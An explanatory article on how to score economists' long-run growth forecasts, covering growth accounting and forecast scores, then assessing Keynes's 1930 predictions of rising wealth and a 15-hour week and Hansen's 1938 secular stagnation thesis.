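# The track record of economists' long-run forecasts of stagnation and abundance

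## How to score a growth forecast made decades ahead

A long-run growth forecast is an estimate of how fast a country's output or income will rise over the coming decades. In one of the best known, the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that a century of growth would make the rich countries four to eight times better off. The American economist Alvin Hansen was gloomier, warning in 1938 that private investment was running out of outlets, and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University has argued since 2012 that the United States faces decades of slow growth. Governments need long-run forecasts too, and the US Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, makes its own.

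Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check against events. Checking them requires some rules because they cover different quantities and periods, and because a small difference in growth rates becomes a large difference in income if it lasts long enough.

### Output, hours and productivity

Most of the forecasts concern real GDP per person, which is a country's inflation-adjusted yearly output divided by its population. Economists use it as a stand-in for average income. It grew by 1.6 percent in the United States in 2025, according to World Bank figures in *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, a series on FRED, the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

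Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Multiply it by the hours that the average person works, counting children and retired people as working none, and the result is GDP per person again:

GDP per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

The growth rates of the two terms on the right add up to approximately the growth rate of GDP per person. The OECD (2019) splits growth this way and calls hours per person "labour utilisation".

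Hours can pull income and productivity a long way apart. Gavin Wright (2006), in *Science, Technology, and Productivity*, a chapter of a standard reference work on American historical statistics, gives the case of 1913 to 1950. GDP per person grew 1.61 percent a year over that period, while output per hour grew 2.48 percent. The working week got shorter and a smaller share of the population had or sought jobs, so hours per person fell by roughly a quarter. An economist in 1913 who forecast growth of 2.5 percent would have been right about productivity and almost a percentage point too high about income. (A percentage point is the unit for differences between rates: growth of 3 percent is one percentage point above growth of 2 percent.)

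Output per hour can itself rise for several reasons. Workers may get more machines or better schooling, or the same workers and machines may simply turn out more than before. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labour, skill or capital does not explain. Economists calculate it by subtraction, with a method that Robert Solow published in 1957:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

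The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. They averaged about 34 and 66 percent in the United States between 1948 and 2000, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015). In 2025, for example, output in American private business outside farming rose 2.6 percent, and the combined input of capital and labour rose 1.7 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) put TFP growth at 0.8 percent after rounding.

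Rearranging Solow's formula links TFP growth to labour productivity, as the same agency's handbook explains on a page called *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Growth in output per hour is roughly TFP growth plus contributions from capital per hour and from a more skilled and experienced workforce. In 2025 these were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points, which account for productivity growth of 2.2 percent, allowing for rounding. Adding the percentage change in hours per person gives the approximate growth in average income.

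TFP deserves some suspicion. Because it is a remainder, every error in measuring the other terms ends up in it, and Wright quotes the economist Moses Abramovitz, who called it a "measure of our ignorance". Its size also depends on the accounting method. When better technology leads firms to buy more machines, Jones attributes the growth from the extra machines to TFP, and by this method TFP supplied 2.2 points of the 2.7 percent yearly growth in output per hour from 2000 to 2007. The official method attributes that growth to capital. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity, output, and inputs*, which covers nearly the same set of businesses, output per hour also grew 2.7 percent a year over that period, but TFP grew only 1.3 percent. Anyone scoring a TFP forecast has to find out which measure the forecaster meant.

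### The American record since 1870

Economists usually test long-run forecasts against the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for more than a century and has good data. Jones combines official figures from 1929 onward with the historian Angus Maddison's estimates for earlier years. In this series, income per person rose nearly seventeenfold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars.

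| Period | Growth of US real GDP per person (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |

These averages are all within about half a percentage point of 2 percent. Growth has been far worse over some shorter periods. In the Great Depression, income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, though by 1939 it had passed its previous peak. Growth has kept varying since then, with the postwar boom followed by a slowdown after 1973, a revival in the late 1990s and another slowdown in the 2000s.

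Growth since then is consistent with the same pattern. Syverson (2026), a productivity specialist at the University of Chicago, puts US labour productivity growth at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent since mid-2022, compared with nearly 3 percent during the 1995–2004 boom. Real GDP per person in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* series.

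### Three scores

Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 1 percent a year for 25 years, and actual growth turns out to be 2 percent. Because growth compounds, the forecast implies that income will rise by 28 percent (1.01²⁵ = 1.28), while actual income rises by 64 percent (1.02²⁵ = 1.64).

The error in the growth rate is the forecast rate minus the actual rate, here −1 percentage point. It is the right score for comparing forecasts with different horizons.

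The level ratio is forecast income at the target date divided by actual income then. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too pessimistic, and a ratio above 1 means it was too optimistic. Here it is 1.28 / 1.64 = 0.78, so actual income is more than a quarter higher than the economist expected. The same one-point error gives a ratio of 0.61 after 50 years and 0.37 after a century. The effect is smaller over short spans. Syverson calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent for ten years would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher.

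Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's ranges. It applies when forecasters give a range and say how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. Statisticians call such a range a credible interval if the probability expresses the forecaster's own belief. An economist is well calibrated if stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true, so if the economist gives many 80 percent ranges, about 80 percent of them should contain the outcome. One range for one country is very little evidence of calibration, since the outcome is either in it or not.

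A forecaster can score well on coverage by giving a range too wide to be useful, such as growth between minus 10 and plus 20 percent. The Winkler score corrects for this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for any miss. For an 80 percent range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside, and a lower total is better. A narrow range that just misses can therefore score the same as a wide one that contains the outcome. If growth turns out to be 0.8 percent, a range of 1 to 3 percent scores 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4, and a range of 0 to 4 percent also scores 4.

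Forecast ranges tend to go wrong at long horizons in particular. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports an example from birth-rate forecasts. Among populations with moderately low fertility, the 80 percent ranges from a model called BayesTFR caught only about 63 percent of outcomes in years 11 to 15. They were narrower than the ranges from two rival models and had worse Winkler scores. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) found in simulations that one method's ranges shrank too quickly as the horizon grew. In the hardest setting, they covered outcomes half as often as they should have. Economists have also tested ranges for growth, at horizons of up to 50 years. But most of the famous forecasters gave a single number or a loose phrase, so their forecasts can be scored only by growth-rate error and level ratio.

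A forecast's score also depends on which figure is used for actual growth. For 2024, the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) gives US labour productivity growth of 2.2 percent for the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 3.0 percent for private business outside farming, and an earlier table from the agency gave 2.7 percent for the same sector. Such gaps shrink over decades but don't disappear. The choice of start and end dates can matter as much. Wright cites average growth in output per hour of 1.74 percent a year for 1973 to 1998, but notes that it was below 1.5 percent between 1978 and 1995.

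### The extrapolation baseline

The test of a growth forecast is whether it came closer to actual growth than the extrapolation baseline, which assumes that the past average growth rate continues. A small error alone doesn't show that the forecaster knew anything. Suppose growth has averaged 2 percent, an economist forecasts a slowdown to 1.5 percent, and growth turns out to be 1.8 percent. The economist was right that growth would slow and missed by only 0.3 percentage points, but the baseline missed by 0.2, so the forecast fails the test.

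Extending the past trend is a hard standard to beat. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, writes that projecting the 2 percent trend forward "has worked out very well historically". That is true, but it slightly overstates how well the method would have worked at the time, because the 2 percent figure comes from looking back over the whole period. A forecaster in 1929 would have had an average of 1.76 percent to project, and growth from then to 2007 averaged 2.23 percent.

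A projection also depends on which period of past growth it uses. In 1973, projecting the postwar boom's 2.50 percent a year forward to 1995 would have given a level ratio of 1.16, an overestimate of 16 percent. Compounding Jones's figures gives about 2.06 percent a year from 1870 to 1973, and projecting that rate would have given a ratio of 1.05. The longer period worked much better in this case, but a period can be too long. The blog Nintil calculates from Maddison's data that US growth averages 1.95 percent a year from 1870 but only 1.76 percent from 1800.

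A baseline forecast that uses the average of past growth fails at a structural break, a lasting change in the growth rate that past data did not show. In Jones's figures for western Europe and the United States, income per person roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then rose more than twentyfold in the next two centuries. No average of earlier growth would have led anyone in 1820 to expect that. Jones thinks growth could also break downward, since by his estimate about 85 percent of US growth since the 1950s came from increases that cannot continue forever, such as rising education and a growing share of output spent on research.

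### Direction, size, cause and consequences

A forecast can be right about direction (whether growth would be faster or slower than in the past) but wrong about size (how much faster or slower), so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" leaves out a lot.

A forecast's explanation is harder to score than its growth rate. Jones divides the 2 percent annual growth of income per person since the 1950s into 1.3 points from total factor productivity (TFP), 0.5 from education and 0.2 from a larger share of people in work. Two economists could both forecast 1.5 percent, one because they think schooling has stopped improving and the other because they think useful inventions are becoming rarer. If growth does turn out to be 1.5 percent, we can't tell from the rate alone whose explanation was right, though perhaps only one of their theories is worth using for the next forecast.

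A forecaster can also predict a technology correctly and still be wrong about its effect on growth. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a present-day desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing is a general-purpose technology, one that changes most industries over decades, as electricity did. Yet US growth stayed near 2 percent. Someone who in 1970 had predicted the exact collapse in the price of computing could easily have concluded that growth was about to take off.

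Some forecasts also cover the consequences of growth for ordinary life, such as how long people work, whether they have jobs, and who gets the gains. Average income does not determine any of these. Wright notes that the American working week fell from more than sixty hours in the mid-nineteenth century to forty in the 1930s. People therefore took part of their rising productivity as free time, and the size of that part could not be worked out from the growth rate. Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week is of this kind and needs to be scored separately from his forecast of wealth.

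### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

Many long-run forecasts are conditional on something else happening. Jones, for example, says that if educational attainment stays flat, its contribution of half a percentage point to growth will vanish. If attainment does stay flat and growth holds at 2 percent anyway, Jones could still be right, because something else may have made up the half point. Checking this would require estimating what growth would have been with more schooling, and that estimate would be open to dispute.

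A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Most of that dispute can be settled only if such systems exist and businesses use them widely. Warnings are hard to score for a related reason. If an economist forecasts stagnation unless the government spends more, and the government then spends more, the absence of stagnation doesn't show whether the economist's theory was right.

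A conditional forecast is easier to score if the forecaster gives the condition a probability. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of a breakthrough that would bring 5 percent growth, and expects 2 percent growth otherwise, has an average forecast of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 percent. We can compare that average with actual growth and, with many such forecasts, check the probabilities too. Older forecasts seldom include such numbers.

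### The forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts are an unfair sample of the forecasts economists have made. They become famous because they were bold, because their authors were already famous, or because events made them look brilliant or foolish. People rarely quote a forecast that growth would continue much as before.

Remembering only the most extreme forecasts can make economists look much less accurate than they were. If nine economists forecast growth rates from 0 to 4 percent in half-point steps, and growth turns out to be 2 percent, their average error is about 1.1 percentage points. If readers decades later remember only the stagnation forecast of 0 percent and the abundance forecast of 4 percent, the average error of the remembered forecasts is 2 points, nearly twice as large. Selective memory can also make forecasters look better than they were, when people forget a dozen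 failed warnings and remember the one that came true. Famous cases are therefore good evidence of how long-run forecasts go wrong, but estimating how often they do requires a collection of forecasts that somebody assembled without looking at the results.

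## Keynes in 1930: rising wealth and a 15-hour week

In October 1930, a year after the Wall Street crash, Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, a short essay about how people would live in 2030. It contains few numbers and no formal model. Keynes had first tried out the ideas in 1928 on several small societies, including one at Winchester College, a boys' school, and he expanded his notes into a lecture in June 1930. A 2008 book collected fourteen papers about the essay, and four Nobel laureates were among the contributors.

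### The forecasts

Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the "standard of life in progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930, which means growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He had western Europe and the United States in mind. He thought even faster progress was possible, and he assumed the eightfold figure when he described life in 2030.

Keynes then drew what he called a startling conclusion. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, humanity would solve the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a century, or at least come within sight of solving it. He expected trouble on the way from technological unemployment, the job losses that follow when employers find ways to save labour faster than anyone finds new uses for it, but he considered this a passing phase.

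In the long run, Keynes expected people to use much of their new wealth to work less. He thought most would still want some work to feel content, so society should share out the remaining work, and "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would satisfy them for a long time. He also expected people to stop admiring the pursuit of wealth, but not for at least another hundred years, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

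Keynes attached no date to the 15-hour week. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2024), which reuses Keynes's title, the economist Jörg Bibow notes that the passage begins "for many ages to come" and concludes that Keynes foresaw a gradual change, not a 15-hour norm by 2030. That reading fits the wording, but Keynes opened this half of the essay by asking readers to suppose that people a hundred years on were eight times better off, and the short week belongs to that picture. It is therefore reasonable to test the prediction on a country that has become about eight times richer.

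### How Keynes reached them

Keynes began with the distant past. Between about 2000 BC and 1700, he thought, the ordinary person's standard of living had hardly changed, because there were few important inventions and capital did not accumulate. Then both began to grow. To show what compound interest can do, he took the £40,000 or so that Queen Elizabeth I invested from the treasure Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. At 3¼ percent a year, he reckoned, it would have grown to £4 billion by 1930, the value of all Britain's foreign investments. (Compounding for 350 years gives nearer £3 billion, which does no harm to the point.)

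Keynes supposed that the world's capital would grow by 2 percent a year over the next century, making it about seven times larger. He judged that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year even in Europe. In the United States, factory output per head had risen by 40 percent between 1919 and 1925.

Keynes never showed how these rates combine into a fourfold to eightfold rise, but Solow's growth accounting, which came 27 years later, provides the calculation. If capital earns about 34 percent of income and the labour force stays the same size, capital growth of 2 percent adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to growth. With 1 point for efficiency, income per person grows by 1.7 percent a year, a 5.3-fold rise in a century, which is well within Keynes's range. The same calculation explains why he worried about population. If the labour force also grew by 1 percent a year,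 new workers would absorb half of the new capital, and income per person would rise only 3.8-fold.

Keynes's other conditions were avoiding wars and civil conflict, leaving scientific matters to science, and saving enough. He expected enough saving to follow if people met the other conditions. He thought the slump of 1930 was minor compared with the long-run growth he forecast. He estimated that economic mismanagement was costing Britain about 7.5 percent of its national income, which growth would make up in five or six years.

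Keynes's argument that wealth would lead to leisure depends on a distinction between absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought absolute needs could be satisfied, and that people would then prefer to spend their energy on something other than getting richer. This is the weakest step in the essay, because he gave no evidence about how much of people's spending serves each kind of need or about the income at which absolute needs are satisfied.

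### Income

The United States has nearly reached the top of Keynes's range. *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars* (2025), DBnomics' copy of the official American figures, shows real gross national product per person rising sevenfold, from $9,868 in 1929 to $68,689 in 2024. The rise is 7.7-fold if measured from 1930, when output had already started to fall. Gross national product differs slightly from GDP because it includes what a country's residents earn abroad and excludes what foreigners earn inside it.

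If growth after 2024 is 1.8 percent a year, within the range of 1.3 to 2.2 percent that FRED gives for 2025 and early 2026, the hundred-year multiple will be 7.6 starting from 1929 or 8.6 starting from 1930. In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (2015) also calculated that the United States was on course for an eightfold increase, and that it had been on course for more than ninefold before the financial crisis of 2007–9.

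Britain has grown more slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts real GDP per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) series *Gross domestic product (Average) per head, CVM market prices* shows a further rise of 12 percent from 2011 to 2024. Joining the two series gives a multiple of about 5.8. ONS (2026) reports growth of 0.9 percent in 2025 and 1.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, raising the multiple to about 5.9. Britain passed fourfold in the 1990s and has no realistic chance of reaching eightfold by 2030.

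| Measure (adjusted for inflation, per person) | Multiple of starting level | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes's forecast, 1930–2030 | 4 to 8 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| US national product, 1929–2024 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| US national product, 1930–2024 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| US disposable income, 1929–2024 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| UK GDP, 1931–2024 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

Disposable income, what households have left after tax, is closer to what most people would call a standard of living. It rose from $7,802 to $52,095 per person in FRED's *Real Disposable Personal Income* (2025), only a little less than output did.

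Extrapolating past growth would have done just as well as Keynes's forecast. The middle of his range is growth of 1.75 percent a year. In Jones's figures the United States had grown by 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, so Keynes was in effect projecting the past, with a margin on either side. Measured by the middle of his range, he was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year for the United States and 0.15 for Britain, which puts his forecast levels for 2024 at 0.75 and 0.87 of the actual levels. Keynes's achievement was to forecast that the trend would continue when, as he complained, many people thought the age of rapid progress was over.

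The forecast also came true even though one of its main conditions, that there be no major war, was not met. A world war began nine years after the essay and held back living standards in Britain. In Crafts's figures, British GDP per person rose 43 percent from 1931 to 1951, but consumption per person rose only 19 percent. In the United States, by contrast, output per person rose more than 80 percent between 1939 and 1944, fell after the war, and in 1947 was still 50 percent higher than in 1939.

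### The working week

Keynes did much worse on hours. Friedman puts the full-time American working week at 69 hours in 1830 and 47 hours in 1930. By 1970 the average week was just under 39 hours, and the decline stopped there. The average was 39.2 hours in 2007, fell to a low of 37.9 in the recession that followed, and was 38.5 in 2012, the same as in 1980 and more than 23 hours above Keynes's forecast of 15.

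Keynes forecast a much faster fall in working hours than had occurred over the previous hundred years, though Friedman calls the forecast roughly consistent with that pattern. The working week shortened by 22 hours, about a third, in the century before 1930, and Keynes forecast that it would shorten by another 32 hours, about two-thirds, by 2030. Another fall of 22 hours would have meant a 25-hour week in 2030, and another fall of a third would have meant a 32-hour week. Both projections would have been too low, but much closer than Keynes's 15 hours.

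British hours fell further than American hours. Crafts counts a male worker's hours over a whole year, so holidays, part-time work and sickness all reduce the total. It fell by just over a quarter, from 2,500 hours in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011. A 15-hour week would be 780 hours a year. Unlike the American week, British hours kept falling after 1970, from 2,157 a year in 1971. Longer holidays account for some of the long-run fall, since the average man had 2.2 weeks off in 1931 and 5.8 in 2011. Bibow adds that Americans work considerably more than western Europeans, even though productivity is similar in the leading European countries.

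Figures for paid hours also leave out housework. According to American data that Crafts cites, men aged 25 to 54 did 44.7 hours of paid work and 5.8 hours of housework and other unpaid work a week in 1930. Women of the same ages did 10.1 hours of paid work and 45.9 of unpaid. By 1970 men did 40.1 hours of paid work and 12.0 of unpaid, and women did 15.7 and 39.1. The combined total for a man and a woman was 106.5 hours in 1930 and 106.9 in 1970. So an average man and an average woman together gained no free time over these decades, even though the paid week was still getting shorter.

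### Free time over a lifetime

Crafts thinks the working week is the wrong unit, because people now live much longer and spend much longer in retirement. He instead compares how many hours outside paid work a 20-year-old British man could expect over the rest of his life in 1931 and in 2011.

A man aged 20 could expect to live another 47.1 years in 1931 and another 59.4 in 2011. Crafts estimates how many of those years the man would spend in retirement. For each age from 50 to 89, he multiplies the years of life remaining by the chance that the man lives to that age, is still in the labour force and then retires. The results add up to 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011, which leaves 42.4 and 43.0 years before retirement. At 2,500 and 1,840 hours a year, these make 106,100 and 79,175 hours of paid work.

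A year has 8,766 hours, of which 5,844 are waking hours if people sleep eight hours a night. Over a lifetime, people had about 275,000 waking hours in 1931 and 347,000 in 2011. Subtracting paid work leaves 169,152 hours in 1931 and 267,959 in 2011, an increase of 58 percent.

Some of that time goes on home production, meaning unpaid work such as cooking and cleaning. To separate it from leisure, Crafts uses time diaries from 1974 and 2014. He has none for 1931, so he assumes that men who had not yet retired did half as much unpaid work that year as in the early 1970s, and also tries a quarter and three-quarters. Leisure rose by 42 percent on his central assumption, and by 37 or 48 percent on the alternatives.

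Keynes never made a lifetime forecast, so Crafts constructs one for comparison. He assumes a 15-hour week until 65, no paid work afterwards, and no increase in men's housework. For life expectancy he uses the mortality rates of 1961, which are close to the limit of improvement projected in a leading forecast from the 1930s.

| Expected hours from age 20, British men | 1931 | 2011 | 2011 as Keynes might have forecast it |
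|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Home production | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
| Leisure | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |

Keynes underestimated the growth in leisure and home production combined, which rose by 58 percent, compared with the 53 percent implied by the constructed forecast. He overestimated the growth in leisure alone, which rose by 42 percent rather than the forecast 56.5 percent. The results differ because of housework. The share of married women with jobs rose from about 10 percent in 1931 to 49 percent in 1971, and men took on more of the work at home. By Crafts's central estimate, unpaid work took up a third of the hours that men gained outside paid work.

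Leisure alone, excluding housework, seems the closer test of Keynes's forecast. He did expect people to enjoy "small duties and tasks and routines", so he might have counted some housework as part of the good life. But he dreaded people having too much free time and not knowing how to fill it, and he would have seen housework as a partial remedy.

A stronger reason not to treat the 58 percent as a vindication is that the extra 12.3 years of life supply about 72,000 of the 99,000 additional hours, while less paid work supplies only 27,000. Keynes's forecast was about work, and the lifetime figures count against it as much as the weekly ones do. A man of 20 in 2011 could expect more than twice as many hours of paid work as a 15-hour week would have required.

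The lifetime figures also assume that a man faces the death rates and retirement habits of a single year for the rest of his life. Men who were 20 in 1931 got about 9.8 years of retirement on average, rather than the 4.7 in those figures, because death rates fell as they aged and people began to retire earlier. By this measure, expected retirement lengthened by eight years between 1931 and 2011, rather than by nearly twelve.

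Even so, the method shows how much leisure comes in retirement, which a weekly figure leaves out. About 37 percent of a man's expected leisure in 2011 came after retirement, compared with 11.5 percent in the constructed forecast. Robert and Edward Skidelsky have objected that it is wrong to concentrate so much leisure at an age when people may be less able to enjoy it. Crafts answers with British survey data from 2011 to 2015, in which people aged 65 or 70 rated their satisfaction with life at about 7.8 out of 10 on average, and 85-year-olds rated theirs at 7.7. Younger adults gave lower scores.

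### Why the week is not 15 hours

A higher wage has two opposing effects on working hours. It makes people richer, so they can afford more free time (the income effect), but it also makes each free hour cost more in lost pay (the substitution effect). Keynes implicitly assumed that the income effect would easily outweigh the substitution effect. Economists have proposed several reasons why it did not, and some fit the evidence much better than others.

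Friedman thinks Keynes was wrong about hours because he was wrong about most people's incomes, which never rose enough to let them work less. Average income rose as Keynes forecast, but median family income did not keep up. In the United States, it grew 2.8 percent a year in real terms from 1947 to 1973 and only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012. At its average rate for the whole period, it would multiply by just over 3.5 in a century, short of the fourfold rise Keynes forecast. Average hourly pay for nonsupervisory workers in private industry outside farming, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then fell to $20.13 by 2013.

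The explanation's main strength is timing, because the American week stopped shrinking just as median income growth slowed. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a commentary that also blames unequal gains, dates the end of falling hours to the 1980s, a little later than the slowdown in Friedman's figures. Some of his numbers are less stark after adjustment. Families became smaller, and his own adjustment for this raises the hundred-year multiple to 4.6, which is within Keynes's range. His series also ends in 2012, when median income was still more than 8 percent below its 2007 level. If the series stops in 2007, growth since 1973 is 0.6 percent a year, which is still a severe slowdown.

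Sharing income gains equally would not have brought the 15-hour week Keynes predicted. Between 1930 and 1970, American output per person nearly tripled and the working week shortened by about 17 percent. Incomes became more equal for most of that period, so ordinary families shared in the growth. If hours had kept responding to income at the same rate, an eightfold rise in everyone's income would have cut the 47-hour week of 1930 to about 33 hours. This rough calculation suggests that unequal gains explain about six of the roughly 24 hours between the actual week and Keynes's prediction.

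The people who prospered have not behaved as the theory predicts. In the British time diaries, men with little education did 356 minutes of paid work a day in 1974 and 318 in 2014, averaged over all seven days. Highly educated men went from 320 minutes, the shortest working day of any group, to 332, which was longer than that of the least educated. Education is only a rough guide to income, but if a lack of money were the main reason people kept working, highly educated men should have been the first to cut their hours. Inequality also widened in nearly all the rich countries, as Friedman notes, yet British men's hours kept falling.

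Work has become less unpleasant, which should make people less keen to cut their hours. In 1870 a quarter of American workers were farmers and another fifth were hired farm labourers. Friedman reports that the two groups together are now barely 1 percent, while professionals and managers have gone from under 5 percent to more than a third. Plenty of lawyers might not mind working 47 hours a week, whereas few people would choose to dig fields for that long if they could afford not to. Better jobs could help to explain why educated men work so long. But they can't explain why the decline in American working hours stopped in the 1970s, since the move from farms and factories to offices was well under way long before then.

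New wants and the pursuit of status are the explanation closest to Keynes's own argument. He knew about relative needs but expected that they would not keep most people at work. Friedman adds two other forces. People get used to higher consumption and then need still more to get the same satisfaction. Some goods also turn from luxuries into necessities once everyone else has them. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and today someone without one loses touch with the rest of society. In cities laid out for drivers, the same is true of someone without a car. Free time can cost money too, and Bibow argues that the leisure industry has become a main source of the spending that keeps people working.

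Habit, status and new necessities must be a large part of why people did not cut their hours as far as Keynes expected, because they took most of their gains as goods. British consumption per person in 2011 was 4.7 times its 1931 level. But the influence of these forces is hard to test. Their timing is also a problem, as it is for the explanation that jobs got better, because telephones and cars were spreading while the American week was still getting shorter. Friedman adds these forces to his theory because slower income growth by itself should have slowed the fall in hours, but does not explain why the fall stopped altogether.

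Crafts's own explanation is that people need to save more for retirement because they live longer, which makes short hours more expensive. A British man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and another 18.3 years in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times as much wealth in 2011 to live equally well. Crafts gives the example of someone who goes half-time at 55, in a pension scheme that pays two-thirds of final salary from 65. This person loses five years' pay before retirement and gets a smaller pension every year afterwards. The total loss is 8.8 years' pay with the life expectancy of 1931 and 11 with that of 2011.

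The idea that people work long hours to save for retirement fits the behaviour of educated men, who expect 5.5 more years of retirement than men with no qualifications. Crafts calls the effect plausible but does not estimate how many hours a week it accounts for. The explanation is less convincing for the United States. Friedman notes that the great majority of Americans save too little for retirement, which would be odd if they were working long hours in order to save.

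### Technological unemployment

Keynes was right that people would hear a great deal about technological unemployment, but his forecast of the unemployment itself was less accurate because new kinds of work kept appearing. Cars, for example, put stable boys and saddlers out of work but created jobs for mechanics and assembly workers. Until the 1970s, American working hours fell while consumption rose, much as he had expected, but hours fell much more slowly than he had predicted.

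He also assumed that workers would share any shortage of work fairly evenly, each working a little less. In 1965 the British economist James Meade described a darker outcome, in which automated industries would need only a small part of the workforce and everyone else would have to compete for badly paid jobs serving the owners of the machines. Friedman thought in 2015 that Meade's outcome was becoming more likely than Keynes's, and that technological unemployment, meaning no job or no worthwhile job, might arrive by 2029.

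## Secular stagnation, forecast in 1938 and again in 2013

Keynes thought that technological unemployment would pass. In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen gave a different reason why people might stay out of work. The paper was his presidential address to the American Economic Association, given in Detroit in December 1938. He argued that private firms were running short of things worth investing in, and that without enough investment the economy could not employ everyone who wanted a job. He called this secular, or long-term, stagnation. The term means a lasting shortage of private investment relative to saving, which leaves an economy short of demand and jobs unless policy fills the gap.

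The idea had nearly disappeared from economics by the 1990s. Then in November 2013 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived it to explain why rich countries were recovering so slowly from the financial crisis of 2007–9. Hansen and Summers were urging governments to act as well as forecasting, so their record is harder to score than Keynes's.

### How saving can cost people their jobs

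Money that people save returns to the economy only if somebody, usually a firm, borrows it to pay for buildings or machines. If people would save 12 percent of national income at full employment, but firms want to invest only 6 percent, goods worth 6 percent of income go unsold. Firms cut production and lay off workers, and incomes fall until people can afford to save only as much as firms invest. The economy can stay in that position for a long time.

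A central bank normally prevents this by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and saving less rewarding. It needs to reach the natural rate of interest, which is the inflation-adjusted ("real") rate at which the economy has full employment and stable inflation. But a central bank cannot push its own rate much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. With inflation of 2 percent, it therefore cannot push the real rate much below minus 2 percent. If the natural rate is minus 3 percent, the real rate stays about a percentage point too high and unemployment persists.

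How much firms want to invest depends largely on growth. Keynes set out the arithmetic in a lecture of February 1937, which O'Rourke (2016), in *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*, treats as the first full statement of the theory. If capital stays in a constant ratio to yearly output, then:

net investment as a share of income = (population growth + growth of output per person) × capital–output ratio

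Keynes took the ratio of capital to annual income to be about 4 and put saving at 8 to 15 percent of income. An economy therefore had to grow by about 2 to 4 percent a year to use its saving, and he doubted that Britain could manage this once its population stopped growing. His 1930 essay had listed little population growth as one of the conditions for abundance, but by 1937 he saw it as a threat to jobs.

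### Hansen's three outlets for investment

Hansen thought investment had three sources: new inventions, new territory and resources, and a growing population. He believed that the last two were running out and that nobody could rely on new inventions.

The American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing by only half as much in the 1930s. The best forecasts available to Hansen put growth in the 1940s at a third of the 1920s figure. Slower population growth would reduce the need for new houses, power lines, water mains and factories for everyday goods. Houses mattered most because they had made up a quarter of net investment in the prosperous years from 1923 to 1929.

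Hansen also argued that the frontier was gone, citing a study that had found no important areas left to settle. He expected foreign investment to play a far smaller part over the next fifty years than it had in the nineteenth century. By his rough estimate, new territory and population growth had together accounted for about half of all the capital created in that century.

By his figures, American output had grown by nearly 4 percent a year before the First World War, and output per person by about 1.5 percent. With Keynes's capital-to-output ratio of 4, growth of nearly 4 percent requires investment of almost 16 percent of income. If the population stopped growing, output would grow by only about 1.5 percent a year, and the investment required would fall to about 6 percent of income, below the bottom of Keynes's range for saving.

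That left technology. Hansen pointed out that great new industries came in leaps, though he did not think invention had ended. Railways and then cars had each set off a long burst of investment, which ended when the industry stopped growing, even if its sales held steady. Nothing of that size had appeared in the 1930s. Newer inventions also seemed to need less capital, and large firms with few competitors could put off buying better machines until the old ones had paid for themselves.

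Hansen added another reason in May 1939, in testimony to a Washington committee investigating the economy. In the *Summary Statement of the Testimony of Dr. Alvin H. Hansen* (1939), he explained that industrial firms set aside large sums to replace worn-out equipment. They could buy much better machines with this money, without borrowing new savings, so even rapid technical progress might not use up those savings.

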